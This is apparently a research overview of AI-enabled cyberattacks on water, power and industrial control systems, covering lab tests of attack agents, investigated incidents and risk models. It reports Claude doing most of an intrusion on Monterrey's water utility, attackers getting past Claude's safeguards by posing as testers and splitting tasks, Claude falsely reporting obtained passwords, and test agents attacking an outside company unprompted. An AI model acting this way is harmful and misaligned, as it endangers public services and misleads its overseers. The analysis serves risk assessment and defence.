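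The different methods of attack can explain the gap between eight hours in one test and 16 minutes in another. Adapting a flaw to a particular controller means getting many small technical details right. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory could often avoid that work by using a default password or a command the equipment already accepted. An attacker chooses the easiest way in, so a plant with weak passwords gains little from controllers that are difficult to exploit. The eight-hour figure may be more relevant to a plant that has fixed its passwords.

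### What an active defender might change

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. Defenders who notice an intruder can disconnect a computer, cancel a password or switch a plant to manual control. The ranges described here had no such defenders, and AISI was planning to add active defences to its own.

A simple model shows why time matters. Suppose that in each hour of an intrusion there is a chance p that staff notice it and throw the agent out. The chance that the agent is still in the network after t hours is

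(1 − p)^t

If p is 10%, an attack that takes GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy (42.6 hours) has about a 1% chance of going undetected. The chance is 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, 57% for that model's fastest run, and 97% for an attack that lasts 16 minutes. The newer model's greater speed would therefore matter much more on a defended network than on AISI's range, where both models succeeded every time they finished.

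The model assumes that each hour carries the same risk. If the risk came from each suspicious command instead, an agent that issued the same commands faster would set off just as many alarms, but staff would have less time to respond. Neither AISI nor Booz Allen penalised noisy behaviour in a way that would show which assumption is more accurate. An agent that risked losing its access might also behave differently, for instance by working slowly and pausing after each step.

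Software is suited to slow attacks in some respects. Thomas told Sabin that AI does not need sleep or run out of patience. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that agents could already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. Both men work for security companies, and neither statement is a measurement. If they are right, a plant cannot rely on a burst of activity to reveal an attack, and the hourly chance of detecting a careful agent could be far below 10%.

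The results could also mislead when several agents use the same network. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. A tester who doesn't fully reset a range between runs could credit the second agent with the first one's work. Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour would let a weak agent exploit a network that its owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

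In most of these tests, an attempt counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal, but a failed attempt can still cause an outage at a utility. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, which is one reason operators hesitate to test their own systems. An agent with a 3 in 10 chance of taking control of a plant may have some further chance of shutting it down by accident.

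In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project at Stanford University, Ho tries to measure this risk by having four models look for security weaknesses in two simulated systems, one of them the controls of a water-treatment works. The benchmark scores whether an agent makes useful progress while keeping the system available. A company that uses an AI agent to test its defences needs to know this, because it would be allowing the agent onto its network without expecting any harm. The result would also matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because an accidental shutdown brings engineers to the site.

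## Investigated attacks on water, power and other utilities

No public investigation has traced a loss of power or water to an attack led by AI. Attackers got no further than office networks in the cases where investigators have shown that AI did most of the work. When attackers did disrupt a service, investigators either found that people had done the work or have not established whether AI helped. This pattern may not last, because AI agents have since moved a robotic arm in a laboratory.

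For each case, the table lists AI's role separately from what the attackers reached and any physical effects. "Not established" means that the evidence neither shows an AI role nor rules one out.

| Case | AI's part | What the attackers reached | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | None | Controls of three power distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | None | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power off for an hour |
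| Poland, December 2025 | None reported at the energy sites | Controllers at about 30 wind and solar sites, and a heating plant's computers | Some controllers disabled, no loss of power or heat |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Networks of a few organisations | None |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Most of the technical work | Office network and the login page of an OT gateway | None reported |
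| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Writing and revising scripts | Exposed controllers, number unknown | None recorded |
| US water systems, 2026 | Not established | Controllers at some of the 100 or more targeted systems | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Not established | Unknown | Plant offline for four days |

### Blackouts and sabotage without AI

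On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distributors for several hours. Language models that could have helped them did not yet exist. The attackers had entered the companies' networks through infected email attachments and spent at least six months learning how the companies worked. They then took over operators' computers and opened the breakers while staff watched the cursors move. They also disabled devices that pass commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Investigators from the US government and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reconstructed the attack.

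In a second attack, on 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer automated the last step by sending commands to breakers at a substation near Kyiv. This cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for an hour. The malware followed instructions that the attackers had prepared, which shows that an attack on a grid can be automated without AI. Analysts at Dragos later argued that the attackers also meant to disable protective relays so that restoring power would damage equipment, but that part of the attack failed. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over both attacks.

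Ten years ago, skilled people could therefore cause a short blackout after months of preparation. AI would change the threat if it let less skilled people do the same, or let skilled people do it much faster.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 damaged equipment but did not cause an outage. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, investigated intrusions at about 30 wind and solar sites and at a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. At the wind and solar sites, the attackers corrupted the built-in software of some controllers. The sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped a program that would have erased the plant's computers.

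Investigators agree that the evidence points to Russia but disagree about which agency was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group that US officials connect to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the erasing program, with medium confidence, to the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written the core of a second erasing program, which the attackers used against a manufacturer. Nobody has reported signs of AI-written code at the energy sites.

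### The Monterrey water utility

The most detailed public case of AI in an attack on a utility comes from Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, where the intrusion began in January. In late February the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these artefacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

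The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data and write up the results in Spanish, and Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed. Dragos therefore called Claude the main technical executor. Claude's largest program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next. A second program, for controlling the hacked computers, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that such work normally takes days or weeks.

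Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to search it for useful information. Claude found a server running software that links the utility's industrial equipment to its office computers. The attacker had not explicitly asked for OT systems, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), but Claude recognised the server as a likely gateway to the equipment, judged it a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected it. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had entered the OT network.

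The attack therefore had no known physical effect on the water supply. Even if a password had worked, Claude would have needed to find out which equipment the gateway controlled and get past any limits on the commands it accepted.

Recognising the gateway changed what the attacker tried to do, though it took no great technical skill, since manufacturers describe such products in public documents. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment or knew much about it. A thief looking for data might once have passed over a server with an unfamiliar industrial name, but utilities can no longer count on that.

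Claude identified the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network. That speed leaves a utility less time to notice an intruder.

### Speed without new OT capability

Dragos concluded that the models had made the attacker faster but added no new OT capability. The techniques were familiar and publicly documented, and the attempt on the gateway relied on password guessing. Despite public fears, Dragos had not found autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure in its investigations.

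Claude supplied only knowledge that an experienced OT specialist would already have, but this attacker was apparently not a specialist and lacked it. If few people have been able to attack utilities because few understand industrial equipment, a model that offers only textbook knowledge could still increase the number who can.

The judgement also dates from May 2026, several months before Booz Allen's models operated equipment they had found themselves. The failure at Monterrey is weak evidence of whether a newer model would fail at the same login page. It does show that a good password helps, because Booz Allen's models made much of their progress using default passwords.

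Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* promotes the case as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", but the company's analysts found only an attempt to enter that environment and no evidence that it succeeded. They also describe the route Claude found as "viable", although it ended at a password prompt. Dragos sells the kind of industrial network monitoring that it recommends in response to the case.

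The attacker's files are good evidence of what the models wrote, but they are a less reliable record of what happened on the victim's network, where the intruder may have done things that don't appear in the recovered files. Dragos found no overlap between the attacker and any group it tracks, so it is unknown whether a state, a criminal gang or one person was responsible.

### The US warning about Siemens controllers

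In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that attackers were using AI against the widely used Siemens S7 family of PLCs. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes the risk as "not theoretical". Attackers were searching the internet for exposed or poorly protected controllers in the United States, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. Some of the targeted controller models are designed for safety functions.

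In the advisory, "AI-assisted development" means that the attackers had AI write scripts from public information about the controllers, then revised the scripts quickly as they tested them. The scripts used a free software library for industrial automation and looked like ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies classify this use of AI as preparation for an attack. They do not describe an AI agent that chose a factory, entered its network and decided what to do there, so this evidence supports calling the attacks AI-assisted rather than AI-led.

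The agencies expect AI to greatly reduce the time and expertise needed to write working attack tools. They do not explain how they knew AI had written these scripts. Investigators can sometimes tell from the style of the code, and can be more certain if they obtain the attacker's conversations with a model. Outsiders cannot judge how confident to be about AI's role without knowing which evidence the agencies had.

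According to the advisory, attackers read data from controllers and also wrote to them. The agencies suggest the attackers may have been exploring, testing their tools or preparing for later sabotage. Elsewhere, they describe writing to controllers as something the attackers were preparing to do in future. The two passages are compatible if the early changes were tests and the later ones would be meant to do harm, but the agencies do not say this.

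They say unauthorised access could lead to interrupted production, injuries and damaged equipment, but they do not report that any of these had happened or say how many sites were affected. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing.

Siemens was less alarmed than the agencies, and a spokesperson told TechCentral.ie that the company had not identified more attacks than usual or any previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. The spokesperson said the attackers were using new techniques against controllers that their owners might have set up badly. Both accounts could be true, since a manufacturer may never hear about someone quietly reading data from a customer's controller, while the NSA might detect it by watching the attackers.

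Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies did not name the attackers. He quotes Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, who called the activity the first half of an operation meant to cause physical effects and said "the second half is cheap".

Dragos' *ZionSiphon* analyses another piece of malware, apparently written to disrupt water treatment and desalination. Its code for recognising industrial equipment was immature or wrong. Dragos estimated that making the malware work would take months and probably require an intrusion into the chosen plant to learn how its process ran. Dragos also regularly finds attempts to create industrial attack tools with language models, so the existence of an AI-written script is weak evidence that it works. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that a Dragos researcher thought alarm about ZionSiphon had probably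 distracted water companies from more serious threats.

The effort an attack requires depends on the attacker's goal. Stopping a pump may take a single command to an exposed controller, but damaging the pump requires knowledge of the particular plant.

### The attacks on American water systems

The physical effects of the attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026 are better established than any use of AI in them. By 31 July, utilities in several states had switched to manual operation and some had told customers to boil their water, according to US officials cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). State officials counted more than 30 targeted systems in Minnesota alone, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). In August, CISA put the national total for July at over 100, according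 to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

One hundred targeted water systems is a large number for one campaign. However, the United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so about one in 1,500 was targeted. "Targeted" can include unsuccessful attacks, and the count does not show how many customers each system served.

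The attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, which could lock a utility out of its equipment. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they also affected water pressure in some towns. Low pressure can let contaminated water seep into pipes through cracks, so officials issue boil-water notices as a precaution. A notice is evidence that service was disrupted, but it doesn't show that the water was poisoned. Staff could keep many plants running by hand, which limited the damage.

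Most accounts blame Iran, with varying confidence. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) described Iran-linked groups as suspects. A week later, TechRadar still called the attribution uncertain. By then, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) had treated Iran's responsibility as settled and described attacks prepared over months.

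CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* makes the case against Iran by citing a long record of attacks on water systems in Israel and the United States, including a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water. It also argues that Iranian hackers tend to publicise their attacks and exaggerate the results. This makes Iran a plausible culprit, but past behaviour is weaker evidence than a server or tool that investigators can connect to a known group. Anyone can find an exposed controller, and a rival could imitate Iran's methods.

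Stronger evidence came on 30 November, when Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). The US government ties the CyberAv3ngers group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2023 the group broke into Israeli-made controllers in several US states and left an anti-Israel message on their screens, according to a US advisory on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) attributes the earlier attacks on American water utilities to the group and reports a new campaign in the United States and Britain.

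Unit 42 found that the group had spent 18 months renting servers and loading them with commercial engineering software. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) describes the activity that followed as manual work by people. Once connected to a controller, the attackers could copy its program, change or delete its instructions and falsify the values on operators' screens. Unit 42, citing CISA, says they rewrote safety instructions and weakened alarms. This goes well beyond the defaced screens of 2023. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) points out that Unit 42 does not report that any water became unsafe.

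### Whether AI helped in the water attacks

The main reason to suspect AI is that the attackers described in the Siemens advisory were using it against a type of controller also involved in the water attacks. Sabin connects the two, and the experts she interviewed thought that AI was reducing the time and skill needed to attack specialised equipment. One said that attackers might previously have had to buy a controller or study its manuals. This is plausible, but the experts gave no forensic evidence that AI had helped attackers at any particular water company, and the advisory does not say that the same people carried out the water attacks.

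Unit 42's findings suggest that the attackers had little need for AI. They reached controllers that were open to the internet and probably used standard engineering software to connect to them, so they needed no custom malware and no flaw unknown to the manufacturer. They had also been attacking water controllers since at least 2023.

The size of the campaign is not a sign of AI either. On one day in November 2025, nine of the group's servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. That averages one probe every 20 seconds, which an ordinary scanning program can easily manage.

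None of this rules out AI, since help from a chatbot often leaves no trace in a victim's records. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) cites a news report that Dragos believed AI had helped write Iran-linked malware used against a water utility. This account is third-hand and doesn't identify the utility or describe the evidence. If correct, it probably concerns a different intrusion, because the campaign Unit 42 investigated did not depend on malware. AI assistance in the July attacks is plausible but unproven, and there is no good evidence that AI led them.

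### The British power plant

A cyberattack took a small British power plant offline for four days in July 2026. The attack became public only on 22 August, when the Telegraph newspaper reported it and blamed hackers linked to Iran. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) presents the attribution as fact in its headline but relies on the Telegraph's report for it. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) is more cautious. Outlets that repeat the Telegraph's account are not independent sources.

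The government said the attack posed no risk to the wider energy system. A national grid must be able to cope with the sudden loss of a plant much larger than this one. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attack is believed to be the first of its kind. It may be the first cyberattack known to have taken a British plant offline, though cyberattacks had already interrupted electricity in Ukraine.

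Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same group attacked the plant and the American water systems. The timing fits, and Unit 42 later reported that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy organisations, which makes Mueller's view more plausible but does not show that the group attacked this plant. Mueller also said that the type of plant and the devices the hackers had accessed were still unknown.

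The four-day shutdown is also hard to interpret. The hackers may have stopped the generator, or the owner may have switched it off while engineers checked the computers. If the owner switched it off, the attack might have halted generation for four days even if it reached only the office network. Repairs to a damaged generator could take longer than four days, so the length of the shutdown suggests, but does not prove, that the harm was modest.

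No public evidence shows that AI had any part in the attack. The plant appears in articles about AI and infrastructure because the attack happened at about the same time as the other attacks.

### How much AI did by itself

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November is a useful comparison, because the company could see the attackers' conversations with its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

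Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The model looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and made four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers and dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless.

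People can keep control of an attack even when an AI does most of the work. If the AI carries out 95 of an intrusion's 100 steps, one of the five decisions left to people may still determine whether the attack happens. Claude also made errors that people had to catch. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Such errors waste a spy's time, but an agent that wrongly reported stopping a pump could ruin a carefully timed attack on a water company.

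Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other investigators would need to check its account. It also had mixed incentives, since the case embarrassed the company but advertised its model's abilities. Still, Anthropic had access to the conversations, so its estimate of the division of labour is better founded than most.

The intrusion in Monterrey similarly led towards OT. Dragos does not give a percentage for how much of the work Claude did, but it describes an exchange of prompts and responses, which suggests that the attacker was involved throughout. Claude still carried out most of the technical steps and identified the gateway, so the intrusion was closer to AI-led than the label "AI-assisted" implies.

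Attacks on ordinary companies have since become faster. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to break into a company's network within hours. That case also involved an office network. An attacker who wanted to cut off water or power could now hand much of the first stage to AI, but no public investigation has documented an agent then operating a utility's equipment.

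In every case described so far where investigators confirmed that AI took part, a person had chosen to attack someone. But Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that in July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked an outside company without being told to.

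## Estimates of how likely and how damaging a large attack would be

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-led attack that stopped a utility, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. Some combine estimates of separate factors, such as how many groups would try and how often they would succeed. Others describe one possible attack and estimate its cost, or ask experts how likely a disaster is.

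### How a risk model works

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from one type of cyberattack as

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Analysts estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and causing the harm. They estimate the chance that each step works if the earlier ones did, then multiply these chances together, because the attack fails if any step fails.

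Suppose ten groups each attack twice a year, and an attack has five steps that each succeed 40% of the time. All five steps succeed about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so 20 attempts a year produce one successful attack about every five years. If each successful attack does $100 million of damage, the expected damage is about $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 50%, attacks succeed 3.1% of the time and the expected damage triples to about $62 million a year. If AI also doubles the number of groups, the expected damage reaches $125 million a year, six times the original figure. Researchers call this increase "uplift".

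Errors multiply in the same way. If the true chance at each step were 30% instead of 40%, the original estimate would be about four times too high.

An expected annual loss also doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller attacks from rare, larger ones. Twenty million dollars a year could mean a $100 million attack every five years or a $100 billion attack every 5,000 years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method deals poorly with rare, extreme losses, because people struggle to account for such losses when estimating an average.

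### A $100 billion attack on the American grid

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. The study estimates that this is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

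One can check this by multiplying the number of people who lose power by the number of days they go without it. The comparison below uses the 2015 attack in Ukraine as the baseline.

| Blackout | People | Duration | Person-days | Multiple of Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 | 6 hours | 56,000 | 1 |
| North America, 2003 (no attacker) | 50 million | 29 hours | 60 million | 1,100 |
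| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | 12,000 |

The result agrees with GovAI's, although the Ukrainian figure is uncertain. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* gives it as 225,000 customers, but one customer may be a whole household. With 2.5 people per customer, the multiple falls to about 5,000. However, some customers had power back within an hour. If all of them had, and each customer were one person, the multiple would be about 75,000.

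GovAI's cost estimate, which works out at $143 per person per day, also looks reasonable. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) puts the cost of the 2003 blackout at under $10 billion and its length at 29 hours or more, which gives at most $166 per person per day. American prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2003, so the same blackout might now cost up to $300 per person per day. At that rate, half as much disruption would cost $100 billion, but that would still be about 6,000 times the disruption caused by the Ukrainian attack.

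Person-days are a crude measure because a week without power is worse than seven separate one-day outages. In a long outage, backup generators run out of fuel, and food and medicine spoil. Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana in late August 2021, many for over a week. More than 80 people died in the storm and its aftermath, some from heat exhaustion.

GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or setting off a cascading failure and then keeping the grid from recovering. AI could not make either attack possible by removing just one technical obstacle. The main constraint appears to be the organisational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

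A rough calculation suggests that this constraint is severe. The attackers in Ukraine spent at least six months preparing to strike three companies. At that pace, a single team would need ten years to prepare attacks on 60, and it would have to stay hidden in every network until the attack. If each company independently had a 10% chance of finding the intruders before then, the chance of escaping detection at all 60 would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. The attackers could prepare spare targets to make up for a few losses, but one discovery might lead the authorities to warn the other companies.

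Some experts think far fewer targets would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a scenario in which losing nine transformers causes widespread outages. Both claims could be true if losing nine transformers would start a blackout but not make it last. The 2003 blackout began with a few failed lines, and most of the attackers' effort in GovAI's scenario may go into preventing repairs for the rest of the week.

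### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

AI companies often promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone cause a certain amount of damage. GovAI concluded that the threat of a $100 billion grid attack was a weak reason to adopt expensive safeguards against that scenario. An AI system that let less skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out without AI, so it is unclear how AI help would change the risk from them.

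GovAI considers $10 billion attacks on the grid qualitatively easier than larger ones and more useful for setting thresholds. At the study's cost per person, such an attack would have to cause about 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. That is only slightly larger than the 2003 blackout, so an attacker who could start a similar cascade would not need to keep the power off for long. But the disruption would be about 1,200 times that of the Ukrainian attack, which puts even the lower threshold well beyond any such attack on record.

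GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017, cost about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of NotPetya and another worm, WannaCry, could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. A worm spreads by itself, so its makers do not have to prepare each target separately. This supports GovAI's view that AI able to help less skilled groups cause $100 billion of damage would probably do so first by some means other than an attack on the grid.

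### Lloyd's blackout scenario

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington DC. According to Insurance Journal, the attack would cost the US economy an estimated $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of this.

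These figures are the costs of an attack if it succeeds. An insurer can use them to check whether it could pay every claim at once, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how likely the attack is, which can't be inferred from its cost. The $243 billion scenario has an expected cost of $243 million a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, but only about $2.4 million if it is one in 100,000.

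Johansmeyer, who worked in the insurance industry, also doubts the scenario's estimate that a blackout affecting 93 million people would cost $243 billion. He notes that this is about twice as many people as the 2003 blackout affected, but more than 24 times the cost. His comparison leaves out how long the power stays off. At the 2003 cost per person per day, losses would reach $243 billion in about 16 days, so the estimate is arithmetically possible but requires a far longer outage than the one in 2003. His stronger point is that no cyberattack of any kind has cost more than $40 billion.

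### Models of attacks on two electric utilities

Murray and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations, published nine risk models in December 2025, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Two of the models describe sabotage of American electric utilities by a well-resourced state group. In one, the group attacks a regional company with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands lose power for hours or days. In the other, it attacks a company with 7 to 9 million customers in several states, and about 1 million lose power.

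Even the larger blackout would affect perhaps 2.5 million people, one fortieth of the number in GovAI's scenario. The attackers in that model hope to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. At the 2003 cost per person, a one-day outage of this size would cost about $400 million, so the attackers would have to keep the power off for several days or do other damage.

The researchers first estimated each factor assuming attackers had no useful AI. They used past cases and figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. The data are limited because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often say nothing.

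They then estimated how AI would change each factor, using two sets of test problems to measure its ability. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. For a particular problem, an estimator imagines an attacker whose AI can solve it and judges how much more often a given step would succeed. Neither test involves operating industrial equipment, so estimates for sabotaging a utility depend heavily on the estimator's judgement.

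Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one model, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their reasons and then revised their answers. Each person had to make 50 sets of estimates, which was too much work to repeat for every model. For the other eight models, including the two for utilities, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

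In the ransomware model, probability estimates from people and from the simulated experts differed by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The people's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. If the same bias affects the utility models, they understate how much AI adds to the risk, but comparing estimates for one type of crime cannot establish that. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder problem, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

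To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. In seven of the nine models, including both utilities, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The exceptions were espionage by a top state and ransomware attacks on large companies.

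The simulated experts thought that AI at that level could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits against the larger utility, but that an AI able to solve every test problem probably could. With the stronger AI, the number of groups attacking large utilities grew relative to the number attacking small ones. The number of successful attacks on large utilities grew less, which suggests that many of the additional attempts would fail.

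These results are very uncertain. In the ransomware model, the average of the human experts' estimates lay above the middle half of the range, which happens when a few very high values pull it up. For example, if eight experts expect AI to double the damage and a ninth expects it to multiply the damage by 50, the average is about a sevenfold increase, which none of them predicted. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures partly so that critics could identify which inputs they disagreed with.

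The researchers make two assumptions that probably inflate their estimates. They assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards, and that defenders do not improve in response. They defend the first by noting that determined users can still get around most safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

The models represent each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) examines the same technique as a basis for setting risk thresholds, using phishing as a case study. Phishing is a better test case than grid sabotage because it happens constantly, so researchers can compare predictions with results.

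### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds, each rating the risks in their own field. On average, they gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

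The 21% figure covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as attacks on power grids, so it is not the chance of a catastrophic grid attack alone. The survey did not measure how much each threat contributed. An expert who feared an AI-designed virus but not blackouts could have given the same answer as one who feared only blackouts.

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. Johansmeyer's records from 1998 to 2024 contain no cyberattack that cost $100 billion. If the annual chance had been 4.6%, there would have been a 28% chance of 27 years without such an attack. The lack of one is therefore only weak evidence against the experts' figure, especially since useful AI did not exist for most of that time.

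Other features of the survey are better reasons for caution. Even with the extra measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which suggests that some experts were reluctant to give very low numbers. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief and report that they are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. A figure of 21% in the survey could therefore correspond to about 2% on one of those platforms.

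Former officials have given more specific warnings but fewer numbers. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), seven former officials and security experts described the attacks they feared most, and several named attacks on water and electricity systems. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worried that AI would help adversaries get into these systems faster and disable the backups. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps within one year or five. He did not say how large it would be, which makes his prediction hard to check.

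These people have seen secret intelligence that academic researchers have not, which is a reason to take their choice of targets seriously. But Axios asked them what a major attack would look like and what worried them most, which encourages alarming answers.

### Keeping the power off

Johansmeyer argues that cyberattacks have done little lasting harm because engineers can usually reverse the damage quickly. He found that only eight of 873 state-linked incidents between 2005 and 2023 involved sabotage or data destruction against energy infrastructure. A state that is already at war has more dependable ways to destroy a power station than hacking it. In April 2022 Russian hackers tried and failed to cut power to about 2 million Ukrainians with software designed to delay repairs. That November, bombing left 4.5 million people without power.

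He thinks a blackout caused by hackers would be unlikely to last a week. GovAI's $100 billion scenario requires a blackout that long, so the two studies largely agree about the hardest part of the attack.

The argument about repairs is weaker if attackers break equipment, which is one of GovAI's two routes. A large transformer can take months to replace, whereas staff can close an open breaker in minutes once they reach it. Johansmeyer's evidence also comes almost entirely from attacks that people carried out by hand or with prepared software. It shows how hard such attacks have been, which he attributes partly to better security, but not how hard they will be when attackers can use agents that find flaws and adapt to unfamiliar equipment.

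He is also sceptical that a blackout would cause riots. The 1977 blackout in New York led to riots, but the much larger one in 2003 did not, and neither did the long outages after Hurricane Ida. Damage estimates depend on this because unrest could cost far more than the lost power. By one account, rioting caused up to 80% of the economic damage in 1977.

### Whether retaliation deters attackers

A state able to black out much of the United States would also have to be willing to do so. Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Axios that the US would respond to a direct attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. GovAI concluded that, outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains the most capable states. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected attackers to choose a few targets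 or a single industry, because using their best methods on everything at once would waste them.

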